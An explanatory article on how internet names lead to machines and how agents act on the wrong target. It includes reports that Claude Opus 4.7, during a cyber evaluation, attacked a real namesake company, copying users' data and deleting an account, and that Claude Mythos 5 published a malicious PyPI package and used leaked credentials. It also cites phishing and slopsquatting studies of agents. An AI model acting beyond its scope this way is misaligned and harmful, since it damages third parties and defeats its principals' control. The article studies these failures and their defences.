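# Verifying whom an AI agent acts on: lessons from internet names, certificates and SSH keys

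## Background: how a name leads to a machine, and how a key proves which machine

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, such as sending requests, paying or installing code. Nearly every action starts from a name, which may refer to a web domain, a software package, a company, a payee or another agent. If the name leads to the wrong thing, an agent can follow its instructions exactly and still harm a stranger. Internet engineers faced this problem long before agents existed, and over about four decades they have built several ways to check what a name leads to. On the web, these checks rely on a directory that turns names into network addresses, and on cryptographic keys that the machine at an address can use to support its claim to a name.

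Suppose a bookkeeper asks an agent to download a supplier registration form from a company's website, www.example.com. The bookkeeper is the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. "www.example.com" is a name. Its referent is what the bookkeeper means by it, namely one particular company and the server on which that company publishes its forms. The agent is a relying party, because it depends on the name leading to the right server. If the name leads to the wrong one, the bookkeeper will type bank details into somebody else's form. When a person downloads the form without an agent, their web browser is the relying party.

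### From the name to an address

Computers on the internet send data to numerical addresses, so a program that has only a name must first look up the address in the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory that maps names to addresses. Domain names form a tree and are written with the most general part on the right. The path to www.example.com starts at an unnamed root and goes through the top-level domain "com", then "example", then "www".

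The agent's software passes the name to a resolver, a program that often runs at the user's internet provider. If the resolver has no stored answers, it sends the query to one of the root servers, whose addresses are part of its configuration. The root server returns a referral, which lists the servers responsible for "com", because it doesn't hold the address for www.example.com. The resolver sends the same query to one of those servers and receives a second referral, to the servers that the holder of example.com has chosen. One of these returns an address, say 192.0.2.10. The resolver passes the address to the agent's software and keeps a copy for as long as the domain's administrator allows, so that it can answer repeat queries immediately.

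No step in that sequence proves anything about who sent the answers, partly for historical reasons. Before DNS, a Network Information Center kept the names and addresses of all hosts in one file, HOSTS.TXT, which every host downloaded. In *Domain names*, the memo that introduced DNS, Mockapetris (1983) judged the file's size and the frequency of its updates to be near the limit of what was manageable. Mockapetris (1987) pointed out in *Domain Concepts and Facilities* that with *n* hosts each downloading a file of roughly *n* lines, the traffic for each new version grew as *n*². DNS was meant to spread the directory over many machines and keep it running. Mockapetris ranked access to information above guarantees of consistency, and a server that could not obtain an update usually kept using the old data. Clients could prefer name servers that they trusted, but the answers carried no signatures.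 These priorities seem reasonable for a research network whose directory was outgrowing a text file.

DNS answers could be forged because a resolver recognised the answer to its question largely by a 16-bit transaction number, which has only 65,536 possible values. An attacker could send the resolver a burst of false answers with guessed numbers, hoping that a correct guess would arrive before the true answer. Even when the numbers are well-chosen random ones, the attacker needs 32,768 guesses on average, according to *Multiple DNS implementations vulnerable to cache poisoning* (2008), a notice from the CERT Coordination Center, which collects and publishes reports of software flaws. Some programs chose their numbers badly, which made guessing easier. The resolver stores a successful forgery in its cache and misdirects everyone who asks it for that name, so engineers call the attack cache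 poisoning.

The stored copies also gave some protection, since an attacker who lost the race had to wait until the true answer expired. In 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a way to avoid the wait. The attacker asks the resolver for many names that do not exist, such as 1.example.com and 2.example.com. Each question opens a new race, and a winning forgery can carry a false referral for the whole domain. Software makers met at Microsoft in March to discuss the flaw, and nearly all of them released patches together on 8 July, according to a timeline kept by DNS-OARC, an association of DNS operators. They had meant to withhold the details until August, but outsiders worked them out and published them within two weeks.

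The patches made resolvers send each question from a randomly chosen port, a second number that a forged answer has to match. This adds about 16 bits, so the attacker faces about 2³², or four billion, combinations. The CERT Coordination Center thought this enough to make the attacks impractical, though not impossible. In *DNS Cache Poisoning Issue ("Kaminsky bug")* (2008), ISC, the organisation behind the widely used DNS program BIND, names DNSSEC as the only full solution. DNSSEC is an extension that adds signatures to DNS data. The web has usually left the lookup fallible and instead tested the machine that the lookup finds.

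### Keys, signatures and hashes

The test needs some cryptography, beginning with the hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short string of fixed length. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash for the functions now in use. A hash therefore works as a fingerprint, so two people can check whether they have the same thousand-page file by comparing 64 characters.

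A key pair is two related numbers that a computer generates together. The owner keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. Computing the private key from the public one is infeasible. To sign a message, the owner's software typically hashes it and combines the hash with the private key to produce a digital signature. Anyone with the message, the signature and the public key can then check whether the signature is valid.

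A "yes" means that something with access to the private key signed exactly this data. It does not identify the signer, and a thief with a copy of the key can produce equally valid signatures. A public key is a long number with no name in it, and an impostor can generate a new key pair in a fraction of a second. The relying party therefore also needs a binding, which is a checkable link between a name and a key.

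### The certificate

The web usually binds a name to a key with a certificate. *PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile* (Cooper, 2008), the internet's standard description of the certificate format, defines certificates as data structures that bind public keys to subjects. A certificate authority (CA) is an organisation that digitally signs certificates to assert that the key belongs to the named subject. For websites, it usually does so after testing that the applicant controls the domain. International standards bodies first published the format, X.509, in 1988, before the web existed, as part of a plan for a global directory. They completed the basic form of the present version in June 1996.

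| Part of the certificate | What it holds | What the relying party does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Serial number | The CA's own number for this certificate | Looks for it on the CA's list of revoked certificates |
| Issuer | The name of the CA | Finds the CA's own certificate |
| Validity | A first and a last date | Rejects the certificate outside those dates |
| Subject | The name of the key's holder, in free-form fields | Ignores it when matching a domain |
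| Subject alternative name | The domain names that the certificate covers | Compares them with the name it set out to reach |
| Public key | The key that goes with those names | Checks the server's signature during the connection |
| CA's signature | A signature over all the other parts | Detects any alteration and ties the contents to the CA |

Revocation, in the first row, means cancelling a certificate before it expires, for example because someone has stolen the private key. The row on the subject reflects a correction of earlier practice, when software read the domain name from a subject field called the Common Name. *Service Identity in TLS* (Saint-Andre and Salz, 2023), the current standard on matching names, forbids this because the field is essentially free text and can be interpreted in more than one way.

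A certificate carries its own signature, so it does not matter who delivers the certificate. Cooper notes that certificates can pass through untrusted servers and sit in unsecured storage. An unsigned DNS answer, by contrast, can be trusted only as much as the path it took.

### The connection

Netscape, which made the leading web browser of the time, brought certificates into ordinary web use in the mid-1990s with a protocol called Secure Sockets Layer (SSL). SSL's successor, Transport Layer Security (TLS), is the protocol behind the "https" at the start of a web address. TLS 1.3 still has the version number 3.4 in its messages, because the numbering continues from SSL 3.0, with TLS 1.0 as 3.1.

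*The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026) specifies a protocol meant to stay secure even if an attacker controls the entire network. In the bookkeeper's errand, the agent's software opens a connection to 192.0.2.10 and sends a greeting that contains a random number and a temporary public value. The server replies with a temporary value of its own. Each side computes the same secret from the two values, which an eavesdropper cannot do, and from then on they encrypt what they send. The connection is now private, but the agent does not yet know who is at the other end.

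The server then sends its certificate. That alone settles nothing, since certificates are public and an impostor can send a copy of the company's. The proof comes in the next message, a signature made with the private key that matches the certificate. What the server signs is tied to a hash of the conversation so far:

Transcript-Hash(M₁, M₂, … Mₙ) = Hash(M₁ ‖ M₂ ‖ … ‖ Mₙ)

Here M₁ to Mₙ are the messages already exchanged, and ‖ means joining them end to end. These messages include the agent's random number, so a signature recorded from an earlier connection will not be valid for a new one. They also include the temporary values, so if an attacker in the middle substitutes its own value to learn the secret, the transcript changes and the server's signature fails the agent's check. Finally, each side sends a short code computed from the shared secret and the transcript, which confirms that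 both hold the same keys and saw the same messages.

Only the server has to prove its identity in this way. This is optional for the client, so the handshake with an ordinary website does not identify the agent that is connecting or whom it is acting for.

A forged DNS answer now does much less damage. It can still send the agent's software to the attacker's machine, but the attacker must present either the company's certificate without the matching private key or a certificate for some other name. Both attempts fail, so the agent doesn't get its form, which is inconvenient but much better than getting a false one.

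### The chain and the root store

To check the CA's signature on the certificate, the agent's software needs the CA's public key, so the problem of knowing whose key it has seems to recur. Cooper explains that a relying party starts with assured copies of only a few CA keys and uses chains of certificates to verify the rest. An intermediate CA signs a typical website's certificate, and a root CA signs the intermediate's certificate. The root signs its own certificate, which is no evidence that the certificate is true, since anyone can sign a statement about themselves.

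The chain ends there because the root is in a root store, the list of CAs that a browser, operating system or program accepts. According to the *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026), the store in Google Chrome consists of root certificates from CAs that "have demonstrated why continued trust in them is justified". Google decides which CAs qualify, using public information and continuing reviews. The lists change often. Wilson (2026), in *Mozilla News*, a briefing from the maker of the Firefox browser, counted changes to 33 roots for March and April 2026, including 13 outright removals. An agent does not necessarily use the same list as its principal's browser. A tool written in Python, for instance, often carries a packaged copy of Mozilla's list, which may be old, so one program can accept a website that another program on the same computer rejects.

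So signatures carry trust along the chain, but that trust originates with people. Hardman's central complaint against the system, in *Where Trust Bottoms Out*, is that the internet addresses machines rather than the people or organisations that control them, and that the link from a key to a name is an administrator's assertion. Hardman is arguing for a rival design, which may colour the complaint, but its description of where the chain ends seems accurate.

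### What the check takes as given

Finally, the client must compare the name it set out to reach, which Saint-Andre and Salz call the "reference identifier", with the names in the server's certificate, the "presented identifiers". It must determine the reference identifier independently of the presented ones. Apart from capital letters and wildcards, the match must be exact, so a certificate for web.example.com fails for www.example.com. A wildcard certificate for \*.example.com covers www.example.com but not forms.www.example.com, because the asterisk stands for only one label. If nothing matches, an automated program should end the connection and log the error. Its developers may offer a setting that turns this behavior off, but it must be on by default.

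The rule also limits how far the client relies on DNS. A lookup may pass through other names on its way to an address, but the client must not accept those names in place of the one it started with unless the application can authenticate them. The result therefore depends on that first name. Saint-Andre and Salz leave its origin to the application, with a warning to take great care. They note that if a user has clicked a link in a phishing message, the client may end up talking to an unexpected service. The phisher's server can hold a valid certificate for the phisher's own domain, in which case every test described above will succeed.

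In the bookkeeper's case, a successful handshake establishes that the machine at the other end could use a private key, and that a CA accepted by the agent's software had bound the matching public key to www.example.com. The bookkeeper wanted the supplier's form, but the handshake does not establish whether the supplier owns that domain, or whether the agent took the name from a signed contract or from an advertisement in a search result. We should therefore ask of this mechanism, and of every alternative to it, exactly what has been verified when a check passes.

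## How an agent can reach the wrong target through a working name

An action reaches the right target only if it meets three conditions. The name must resolve, meaning that some machine, package or account answers to it. The responder must be entitled to the name under the rules of the system that assigns it. And the responder must be the referent, the one the principal meant. On the web, DNS resolves the name and a certificate is evidence of entitlement, but both can be in order when the responder is not the referent. In 2026, this kind of mismatch led an AI model to attack a real company.

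### A fictional company with a real namesake

AI companies test how well their models can break into computer systems, partly to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. In a common format, the capture-the-flag exercise, testers hide secret information (the "flag") on a target machine and the model tries to retrieve it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran some of these exercises with a partner called Irregular. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of a made-up company's chat application. The prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but it did not define a scope (the targets and actions that the principal permits). The model did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

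In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, described in an assessment published in September 2026, the model took about 1,800 actions against the intended target without finding the flag. It then searched for anything else that belonged to the company, and found a real business with a nearly identical name and a live web application. It downloaded all users' email addresses, copied chat histories, deleted a user account, and stopped only when the application no longer responded. Three other runs of the same exercise also ended in attacks on this business.

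The domain resolved correctly, and the business was its rightful holder. An ordinary certificate check would have confirmed this but would not have shown the agent that it had the wrong target. Opus 4.7 noted in its reasoning that the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise because its website was reachable from the exercise network and the names matched. Anthropic's later experiments on the transcripts suggest that the model's behaviour depended more on whether the attack seemed authorised than on whether the target seemed real.

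Anthropic gave its first account on 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In that account, the fictional company "shared a name" with an active web domain, while in the September account the names were "nearly identical". If the names did differ slightly, an exact comparison like the one TLS clients make would have distinguished the two companies, provided that the exercise had given the model an exact name to compare. The July account mentions stolen credentials and access to several hundred rows of production data. The September account adds that the model modified and deleted records.

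The larger change is in Anthropic's explanation of the cause. In July Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, on the grounds that Claude had believed the real systems were part of a simulation. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed. It now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness. The original explanation was always weak for Opus 4.7, because the July account reports that the model recognised the system as real in all four runs. The two diagnoses are still compatible, since the attack would have been prevented either by a properly closed test or by an agent that stopped to ask whose website it had found.

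### A package name that nobody held

Another of Irregular's exercises involved PyPI, the public registry from which most Python programmers install their software. Claude Mythos 5 found a document inside the simulated company with instructions for new developers to install a Python package that did not exist. The model registered the package's name on the real PyPI and published malicious code under it, expecting the simulated company's systems to install the package.

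The package stayed online for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it, and 15 outside systems installed it in that time. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security vendors, which routinely install new packages to look for malware. One vendor's scanner leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to get into the vendor's live database. The model had never targeted this vendor and had not known that it existed.

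Two names failed to identify the intended target here. The fictional developers' instructions used a name that anyone could claim, so it came to refer to whatever the first claimant published. Nobody else held the name, so PyPI had no reason to treat the model as an impostor. The model also misidentified PyPI itself, since by its stated reasoning it was uploading to an imitation of the registry. Early in the run it wrote that publishing to the real one would be "NOT okay", but it then concluded that this wasn't the real one, partly because it didn't recognise the certificate authorities behind its connections. Those authorities were genuine, so the model treated evidence that normally shows a client it has reached the real server as a sign of a fake.

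### Five ways in which a name can mislead

In both incidents, as in every row of the table below, the agent ends up with something its principal did not mean.

| Failure | Example | Does the name resolve? | Is the responder entitled to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | A real business has the name of a company in an exercise | Yes | Yes |
| Unclaimed name | Setup instructions mention a package that nobody has published | Once somebody registers it | Yes, as the first to register |
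| Lookalike | A fake shop uses a misspelling of a retailer's domain | Yes | Yes, to the misspelled name |
| Name that has changed hands | A stranger buys a domain after its owner lets it lapse | Yes | Yes, since the purchase |
| Name invented by the model | A chatbot recommends a plausible package that does not exist | Once somebody registers it | Yes, as the first to register |

As the last column shows, better proof that someone is entitled to a name does not solve the problem. The impostors in these cases hold the names they use, so they don't need to break any cryptography.

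Collisions are hard to count. Anthropic's July review covered 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. It found six in which a model broke into a real organisation's systems, and four of those were the attacks on the namesake. The September assessment added a seventh run, and a scan of roughly 481 million transcripts found no other cases of similar severity. These numbers don't establish a low error rate for collisions, because a run can go wrong in this way only if its target has a real namesake for the model to find.

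An agent can also mistake a production system for a test system when no name is involved. In one of the other runs, an internal research model's target machine shut down halfway through the exercise. The model searched for the target at neighbouring network addresses, took the machines there for other competitors' targets, and broke into a company unconnected with the exercise. It stopped when it recognised that the company was real.

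### Lookalikes and fake shops

Impostors imitate names in several ways. *ClaimMirage* (2026) distinguishes typosquatting, which uses a misspelling, from combosquatting, which adds other words to a brand name. A careful reader can catch either imitation, but only by comparing it with the correct name.

Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues (2026), in *CredLeakBench*, tested whether agents make this comparison. They built login pages for 15 fictional services, gave seven agents a link and account details, and asked them to sign in. Half of the links led to phishing pages. The agents sent credentials to these pages in between 20% of runs (Claude Sonnet 5) and 77% (Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model). The rates varied a lot with the type of deception:

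| What was wrong with the destination | Lowest leak rate among the seven models | Highest leak rate |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelled domain | 6% | 75% |
| Right name with the wrong ending | 34% | 75% |
| Look-alike characters | 0% | 56% |
| Service's name placed under an unrelated domain | 9% | 81% |
| Right domain, but no encryption | 81% | 94% |

In the last row, unlike the others, the agent had the right name, but without encryption it had no proof that the responder was entitled to it. These cases made up an eighth of the phishing runs and push up the overall rates. A model that does well on one test can do very badly on the other. Claude Opus 4.8 leaked credentials in 9% of the runs with a misspelled domain and in 91% of those without encryption.

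In one condition the researchers told the agents each service's official domain and instructed them to compare it with the page's domain. GPT-5-mini's leak rate fell from 72% to 22%, and Opus 4.8's from 47% to 12%. Opus 4.8 also stopped refusing genuine logins, which it had done in 19% of cases without this help. It still leaked in about one run in eight, which matches the share of unencrypted cases, so the comparison probably eliminated nearly all of its errors with lookalikes. Llama 3.1 8B still leaked in 72% of runs. For the more capable models, at least, much of the difficulty seems to come from not being told which domain the principal means.

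Agents did much worse when they had to find the right destination themselves than when they only had to avoid a wrong one. In another part of the study, an email with a phishing link referred to a task the user really needed to complete, and a trustworthy address was available in the account records or an older message. The best model ignored the link and signed in at the genuine site in 28% of cases, and Opus 4.8 never did.

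Shopping agents can make a similar mistake. Guardio's *Scamlexity* describes how the security company used an AI tool in August 2025 to build a fake Walmart shop from a single prompt, then sent Comet, a browser with a built-in agent, to buy an Apple Watch there. Engadget's *AI browsers may be the best thing that ever happened to scammers* reports that Comet completed the purchase even though the logo and web address were obviously wrong. Guardio repeated the test several times, and The Hacker News' *Comet AI Browser* (2025) reports that Comet stopped only occasionally. Guardio sells protection against such scams, and its demonstration on one product does not measure how often agents fall for them.

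A much larger test found lower but still worrying rates. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ScamWorld*, rebuilt 363 reported scam websites on their own machines and sent agents based on six models to run ordinary errands on them. The agents completed the payment or other final step in 11% to 35% of cases, depending on the model. Sites that impersonated a brand or an authority deceived them in 10% to 23% of cases, and shops that would never deliver the goods did so in 16% to 49%.

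Only the impersonation figure clearly measures a reference failure. When a dishonest shop trades under its own name, the name refers to the correct shop, and an identity check would not reveal that the shop won't send the watch. The study also starts with the agent already on the site, so it doesn't cover how the agent got there. But it does show that the agents gave little weight to names. Hiding the web address barely changed their behaviour, and only 3% of the responses that raised a suspicion relied on the address alone. When the researchers allowed two of the models to consult other websites, neither did so in 100 attempts.

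When asked directly whether a site was a scam, however, the same agents identified 97% of the scam sites, including 95% of those that had deceived them. Because the instructions differed, it is impossible to tell what the agents had noticed the first time. Developers can still conclude that an agent's skill at judging websites is a poor guide to whether it will judge them while doing another task.

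### Names with a past

A name that was correct when someone wrote it down can also be wrong by the time an agent uses it. In February 2024 a new owner legitimately took over polyfill.io, a domain from which many websites loaded shared code. In June the security company Sansec reported that more than 100,000 sites embedded code from the same domain, and that it had begun sending malicious code to some visitors.

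Agents are particularly prone to reaching the wrong target through a working name, because a language model's knowledge of who holds a name dates from its training. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, found that five recent models still suggested at least 23 package names under which somebody had once published malware, even though the registries had removed the malicious packages. Researchers have paid less attention to how often agents follow a name to a new, hostile owner.

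### Names that the model makes up

A language model generates a package name as it does any other text, by predicting what is likely to come next, and a likely name need not exist. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2025) reports the first large measurement of how often this happens, using 576,000 code samples from 16 models. According to *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (Nesbitt, 2025), 19.7% of the suggested packages did not exist, and the models invented 205,474 different names. Registering such a name in the hope that somebody will install it is called "slopsquatting", a term that came out of a conversation between Nesbitt and Seth Larson in April 2025.

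The 19.7% figure is now a poor guide to leading models. Even in the original study, commercial models averaged 5.2% and open ones 21.7%. Churilov put the same questions to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, and collected 199,840 answers. The models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names in their answers. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model of the five, did about as well as the others, so the gap between open and commercial models seems to have closed among leading models. The best of the five was no better than the best model of 2024.

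These numbers come from a corrected version of the paper, dated November 2026. Earlier versions gave 4.6% to 6.1%. Those rates were too high because they were based on outdated package lists and counted some correct code as wrong, since a Python program can load a package under a different name from the one used to install it. Churilov then checked every name against the live registries and lowered each model's rate by about a fifth. The models had no access to search, which an agent often has, so an agent's rate could well be lower.

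Small models still hallucinate packages much more often. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports an average rate of 24.7% for Python across eight models, some of them very small by current standards. The rate fell to 11.5% when the models could first retrieve relevant information.

An invented name does harm only if somebody registers it, and an attacker can profit only from names that models repeat. Churilov found 104 names that all five models had invented, 54 of which differed from a real package's name by one character. So far, few invented names have been registered. Of 2,282, only 25 had an owner within about six months, and at least one of those had carried malware. A list of the names shared by the most models was accidentally public during that time, but those names were not registered noticeably more often than the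 rest. Some of the new owners may be researchers who wanted to keep attackers from using the names.

The error rates are far higher when a name has two parts and the user supplies only one. Programmers usually ask for a code repository by its project name, but its full name on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, also includes the owner's account. In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) found that models guessed the wrong owner for 92% of recent repositories that were popular at the time. A project can become popular long after a model's training ends, and the owner's name is often unrelated to the project, so the model has little basis for guessing it. The researchers also tested finished coding assistants, which could in principle have looked up the owner. In 7 to 20 of every 20 trials, these assistants fetched a repository that the researchers had placed under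 a wrongly guessed name.

Models make up web addresses too. *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain* (2025) describes generated code that refers to nonexistent domains and GitHub accounts, or to expired domains, any of which a stranger could register. In 2025 the security company Netcraft asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models where to log in to the websites of 50 well-known brands. According to Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*, the answers contained 97 different domains, of which 64 belonged to the right brand, 28 were unregistered or inactive, and 5 belonged to unrelated businesses.

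Netcraft's count doesn't show how often users would be sent to the wrong site, because it gives a domain the model suggested once the same weight as one it suggested every time. It therefore doesn't support Netcraft's conclusion that more than one in three users could end up at a site the brand doesn't own. The models Netcraft tested are also old by now. The finding that smaller banks fared worse than global brands is more likely to still hold, since training data will contain less about those banks.

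### Zooko's triangle

A better naming system might not prevent all this. In 2001 the programmer Zooko Wilcox-O'Hearn conjectured that a name can have at most two of three desirable properties, a trade-off now known as Zooko's triangle. A name is human-readable if people can recognise and remember it, secure if nobody can make it lead to anything except what its holder chose, and decentralised if no single authority decides who holds it.

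Domain names with certificates are readable and fairly secure, but they depend on registries and certificate authorities. A public key used as a name is secure and needs no authority, because its owner can prove possession with a signature, but few people can recognise a string of 64 characters. Display names on many chat services are readable, but anyone can choose a name that someone else already uses.

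The triangle has never been proved, and some systems appear to be exceptions. In January 2011 Aaron Swartz proposed keeping names in a public ledger like the one Bitcoin uses for payments. Many computers hold copies of the ledger and agree on the order of its entries, so the first person to register a name gets it without a registry's approval. Namecoin did this later that year, and the Ethereum Name Service has since done something similar. These names are readable, and an attacker would have to overpower or corrupt much of the network to reassign one.

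Whether this counts as a full escape depends on how strictly one reads the definitions. The system is secure only if honest participants control most of the network's computing power, and everyone still has to accept the same ledger. Kalodner and colleagues examined Namecoin in 2015 and found that only 28 of its about 120,000 registered names had real content and were not held by squatters. Giving each name to the first claimant encourages people to claim names that others will want.

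The ledger would not have helped in the collision case either. The real business would have registered its name there, just as it had registered its domain, and Opus 4.7 would still have attacked the business. The name would have been readable, decentralised and secure, but "secure" in Wilcox-O'Hearn's sense means that a name leads to its holder, and the domain already did.

### Petnames and local names

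Another response to the triangle drops the requirement that everyone use the same names. In a petname system, which Marc Stiegler described in a 2005 introduction, each user keeps a private list of their own names for other people's keys. A phone's contact list works in much the same way, with "Mum" leading to a different number on every phone. The key is secure and needs no authority, and the petname is readable, so together they supply all three properties. A stranger can propose a nickname for itself, but the software must display it differently from a petname so that nobody can get onto the list by choosing a familiar name.

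Ronald Rivest and Butler Lampson had worked out a related idea in 1996 in the Simple Distributed Security Infrastructure (SDSI). In SDSI every key has its own set of local names, and its owner can sign and publish them so that other people can use them. Write *K* *n* for the name *n* as the owner of key *K* uses it. Names can then be chained by a simple rule:

if *K* *n*₁ → *K*₁ and *K*₁ *n*₂ → *K*₂, then *K* *n*₁ *n*₂ → *K*₂

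Suppose the bookkeeper's name "auditor" leads to the auditor's key, and the auditor has published a key under the name "bank". The bookkeeper's agent can follow "auditor's bank" to that key, even if thousands of other people use "bank" for something else. The result is only as reliable as the auditor's list, but the name shows that the bookkeeper is relying on the auditor.

Both designs do better than a global name in the collision case. Suppose the fictional company was called Acme. With petnames, the people who built the exercise would have put "Acme" on the model's list next to the key of the machine they had prepared. The real business would have had a different key, so even if it called itself Acme on its website, the model's software would have shown it as an unknown party with a familiar nickname. In SDSI, the target would have been "Irregular's Acme". Irregular had never signed a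 statement about the real business, so no chain of names would have led to it. The same reasoning applies to lookalikes. The results of Ahmed and colleagues give this some support, because an official domain in the agent's instructions works much like an entry on a private list.

Either design might have failed to stop the attack. Opus 4.7 had the right target for about 1,800 actions and then looked for others, so it might have ignored the missing petname just as it ignored whether it had permission. To prevent the attack, the software would have had to refuse any action against a party not on the list, as a scope list does.

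Such a refusal works much better in a test with one known target than on ordinary errands, which often involve someone new. When the bookkeeper first deals with a supplier, the list has no entry for it, and somebody has to take the key from a contract, a phone call or a website. If that source is wrong, the agent will reach the wrong company every time it uses the petname.

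## What a certificate proves: control of a name

Most websites now get their certificates without anyone at the CA reviewing the application. A program on the web server requests a certificate, and a program at the CA tests whether the applicant can change something under the domain name. This test is called domain validation, and if the applicant passes, the CA signs the certificate. An agent that accepts the certificate learns at most what the CA learned from the test.

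### How a CA tests for control

Website administrators used to copy codes by hand between a CA's web page and their own server. *Automatic Certificate Management Environment (ACME)* (Barnes, Hoffman-Andrews and colleagues, 2019) estimates from informal tests that this took one to three hours per domain. The ACME protocol automates the exchange, and Let's Encrypt, a free non-profit CA, uses it to issue all its certificates. Suppose the supplier's administrator wants a certificate for www.example.com.

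1. The administrator's software generates a key pair for an account and registers the public key with the CA. It signs its later requests with the private key.
2. It sends an order that lists the names the certificate should cover.
3. The CA replies with one or more challenges. Each contains a token, a random value too long to guess.
4. The software publishes a response under the domain, either in a file on the website or in a DNS record, and tells the CA that it is ready. The CA fetches the file or record and compares it with the response it expects.
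5. If they match, the software sends the public key that the website will use. The CA puts the key and the name into a certificate and signs it, and the software downloads the result.

The response combines the token with a hash of the account's public key:

response = token ‖ "." ‖ Hash(account public key)

For the web-file proof, the software puts this string in a file in the folder /.well-known/acme-challenge/ on the website. For the DNS proof, it puts a hash of the string in a text record at \_acme-challenge.www.example.com.

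The response includes a hash of the account key to stop an attacker who sits between the administrator and the CA, perhaps at a company that carries the CA's traffic. If the response were just the token, the attacker could hold back the administrator's order, send the same order from its own account, and pass the CA's token on to the administrator. The administrator would publish the token, and the CA would credit the attacker's account with control of the name. With the hash, the administrator's file works only for the administrator's account.

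A successful test therefore shows only that, at a certain time and as seen from the CA's computers, whoever held a certain account key could publish chosen content under this name. Barnes and colleagues note that for a domain-validated certificate the CA need not try to find out who the applicant is in the real world.

Several parties can have control in this sense at once. If the supplier rents its web server, the hosting company can pass the test too, and Barnes and colleagues concede that the protocol cannot prevent this. Some websites let ordinary users write to the folder that the CA inspects, so any of those users can pass the test. Others redirect every request for an unknown page to a second domain, whose owner can then pass it.

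An older method makes the same kind of mistake easier. The CA emails a code to an address at the domain, such as admin@ or hostmaster@, and assumes that only an administrator reads that mailbox. In 2015 a Finnish customer of Microsoft's email service registered the unclaimed address hostmaster@live.fi and obtained a certificate for live.fi. The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, the rules that CAs and browser makers have agreed on, ban this method from March 2028.

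The test can also be old. Under the same rules, a CA may reuse a successful test for 200 days, and the certificate may then last another 200, so an agent could be relying on a test that is 400 days old. If the domain has changed hands since the test, the previous owner may still have a working certificate for it. The limits will fall in stages, to 10 days for the test and 47 for the certificate in March 2029.

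### Identity and honesty

A phisher who registers a misspelled domain controls it as fully as any honest owner and can get a certificate for it within minutes. Between January 2016 and early March 2017, Let's Encrypt issued 15,270 certificates for names containing "PayPal". Vincent Lynch, who counted them for a company that sells certificates, checked a sample of 1,000 and judged that almost 97% belonged to phishing sites. The security company PhishLabs found encryption on a quarter of phishing sites in the third quarter of 2017, on half of them a year later, and on 84% at the end of 2020. By 2023, Google said nearly all phishing sites used it. That year Chrome replaced the padlock in its address bar with a neutral symbol, because many users thought the padlock meant a site was trustworthy.

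CAs also sell certificates that name an organisation. For organisation validation, the CA must verify the applicant's name and address through a government agency, a reliable database, a site visit or a letter of attestation from someone such as a lawyer. Extended validation (EV), which dates from 2007, adds stricter checks of the company's legal registration and of the applicant's authority to act for it. An EV certificate also includes the company's registration number and place of registration.

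| Level | What the CA checks | What the relying party learns |
|---|---|---|
| Domain validation | Control of the domain | The domain name |
| Organisation validation | Control, plus the organisation's name and address | The name and location of an organisation |
| Extended validation | Control, plus legal registration and the applicant's authority | A registered company, with its number and jurisdiction |

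The guidelines for EV certificates, which *Similarity between EVG input and EVG output (81.98%)* reproduces, were written in the expectation that browsers would show the organisation's details in a special way, as "trustworthy confirmation" of who controls a website. For about a decade the main browsers did so, usually by showing the company's name in green next to the web address.

In December 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll showed that a verified company name could still mislead users. The payment company Stripe, Inc is registered in Delaware, so Carroll registered another Stripe, Inc in Kentucky and obtained an EV certificate for it. This was legal because each American state keeps its own register. The registration cost $100 and the certificate $77, and together they took him less than an hour of work. Chrome showed "Stripe, Inc [US]" beside the address of Carroll's site. Apple's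 Safari was worse, because it showed the company name instead of the address. The CA had the facts right, although it later revoked the certificate.

This was the same kind of collision that led Claude Opus 4.7 to a real business, but between company names instead of domain names. The browser left out the state and the registration number, which would have distinguished the two companies. Software could do better than people here if a contract gave an agent the supplier's registration number, because the agent could compare it exactly with the one in an EV certificate. But most websites have only domain-validated certificates, so the agent would usually have no registration number to check against.

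A more basic problem was that people did not use the indicator. In 2007, Jackson and colleagues at Stanford and Microsoft tested it by asking 27 people to classify websites as real or fake. Participants who saw the indicator without training did no better than a control group who never saw it. Those who first read the browser's help page on the subject were more likely to accept both real and fake sites, unless the browser displayed an explicit phishing warning. Each group had only about nine people, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

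In a 2008 eye-tracking study of 28 people, Sobey and colleagues at Carleton University found that none of them noticed the EV indicator planned for Firefox. A more prominent indicator that the researchers designed did attract attention, so the original's small size was part of the problem.

The best evidence comes from *The Web's Identity Crisis* (2019), in which Thompson and colleagues at Google switched off the company-name indicator for some Chrome users and compared their behaviour with other users'. The experiment was orders of magnitude larger than the laboratory studies, and it observed people during their normal browsing. Most measures of behaviour did not change. The researchers could not tell whether a user should have been suspicious, but if people had relied on the company name, its absence ought to have made more of them hesitate. Apple had already dropped the name from Safari's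 address bar in 2018. In autumn 2019, Chrome and Firefox moved it to a secondary panel, where few people will look for it.

### Capturing the route

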